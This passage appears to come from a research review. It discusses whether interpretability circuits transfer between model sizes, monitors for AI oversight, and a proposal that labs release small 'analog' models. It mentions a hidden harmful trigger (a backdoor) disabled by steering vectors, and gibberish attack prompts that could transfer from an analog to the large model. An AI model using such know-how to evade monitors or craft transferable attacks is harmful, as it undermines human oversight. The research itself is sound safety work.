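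A head can be a single point of failure for a task without being a circuit for that task. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer, so removing it might damage everything the model does afterwards. Control removals in other layers did no such damage, but they don't show whether the first-layer head matters for these tasks in particular.

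Venkatesh also found that Qwen, unlike Pythia, relied on the same heads for easy and hard facts. For Pythia-6.9B, 4 removals were enough on the 357 facts it could recall, but 93 were needed on the 84 facts that all the Pythia models could recall. If a circuit changes this much between two sets of questions in one model, researchers can't expect it to work the same way in another model. Qwen's circuits were stable across questions, but their most important heads were in a different layer at 1.5 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion.

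An overseer should therefore treat a circuit found in an old model as a hypothesis about the new one and repeat the interventions there, including on an unrelated task that the circuit should not affect. Tracing circuits through neurons could reduce the work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as dictionary features, so researchers can trace circuits without first training a dictionary for the new model.

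Much oversight doesn't need circuits, since a monitor only needs a reading that works. Explaining why a model misbehaved may require a circuit, but researchers have to trace it in that model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists both monitoring and investigating misbehavior among the current priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which previously focused on decomposing models completely.

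### Small analogs of frontier models

Outside researchers can't see the activations of proprietary models. To help them, *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to release the weights of a small "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have a similar design and 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters. The laboratory would train it on the large model's training data and then on its outputs. Researchers could develop safety tools on the analog, and the laboratory would transfer them to the large model.

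The proposal relies heavily on two studies of steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues found a vector that disabled a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. When they mapped it to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and a 3-billion-parameter Llama with the same kind of trigger, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. Lee and colleagues moved seven vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, and the vectors worked as well as those made for the larger model.

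The larger model in these tests had at most about eight times as many parameters as the smaller one, but under the proposal it would have 20 to 200 times as many. Bakker and Louizos moved a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion one with little loss, but that probe may detect only which answer the model favours. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as a reason to expect transfer, but the evidence for its strongest form has since weakened.

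An analog would help most with the less specific findings. Researchers could use it to learn which concepts are worth probing for, which training examples give robust probes and which shortcuts to test for. It would help less with circuits. Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 7% as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, just above the proposed limit, yet its most important head for names was at the opposite end of the network from the larger model's. A clean result on an analog also would not show that the large model is safe, because some effects are much weaker in smaller models. The reversal of the factuality direction during role play was strong in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and barely visible in the 4-billion-parameter one.

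Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. This seems too low if the analog has to learn from the same data. The estimate includes 5,700 GPU-hours of initial training, which at typical speeds covers roughly 170 billion tokens, while the Qwen2.5 models each trained on 18 trillion. Training the analog on that many would take about 100 times as long and cost around $7 million at the same prices. That is still less than a tenth of the frontier budget used in the estimate, so cost isn't a strong objection to building an analog.

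Security is a more serious concern, because attacks may transfer along with safety tools. An analog trained on the same data and outputs would be unusually useful for finding gibberish prompts that also work on the large model. The proposal does require a security evaluation before release and allows up to three months for it.

The proposal also gives outsiders no way to check whether a monitor they build works on the large model, which is the one people use. Fitting a mapping between the two models requires activations from both, and outsiders would have only the analog's. A stronger rule would require the laboratory to run outsiders' monitors on the large model, using labelled cases the laboratory did not choose, and to publish how many of the harmful cases the monitors catch at a fixed false-positive rate.
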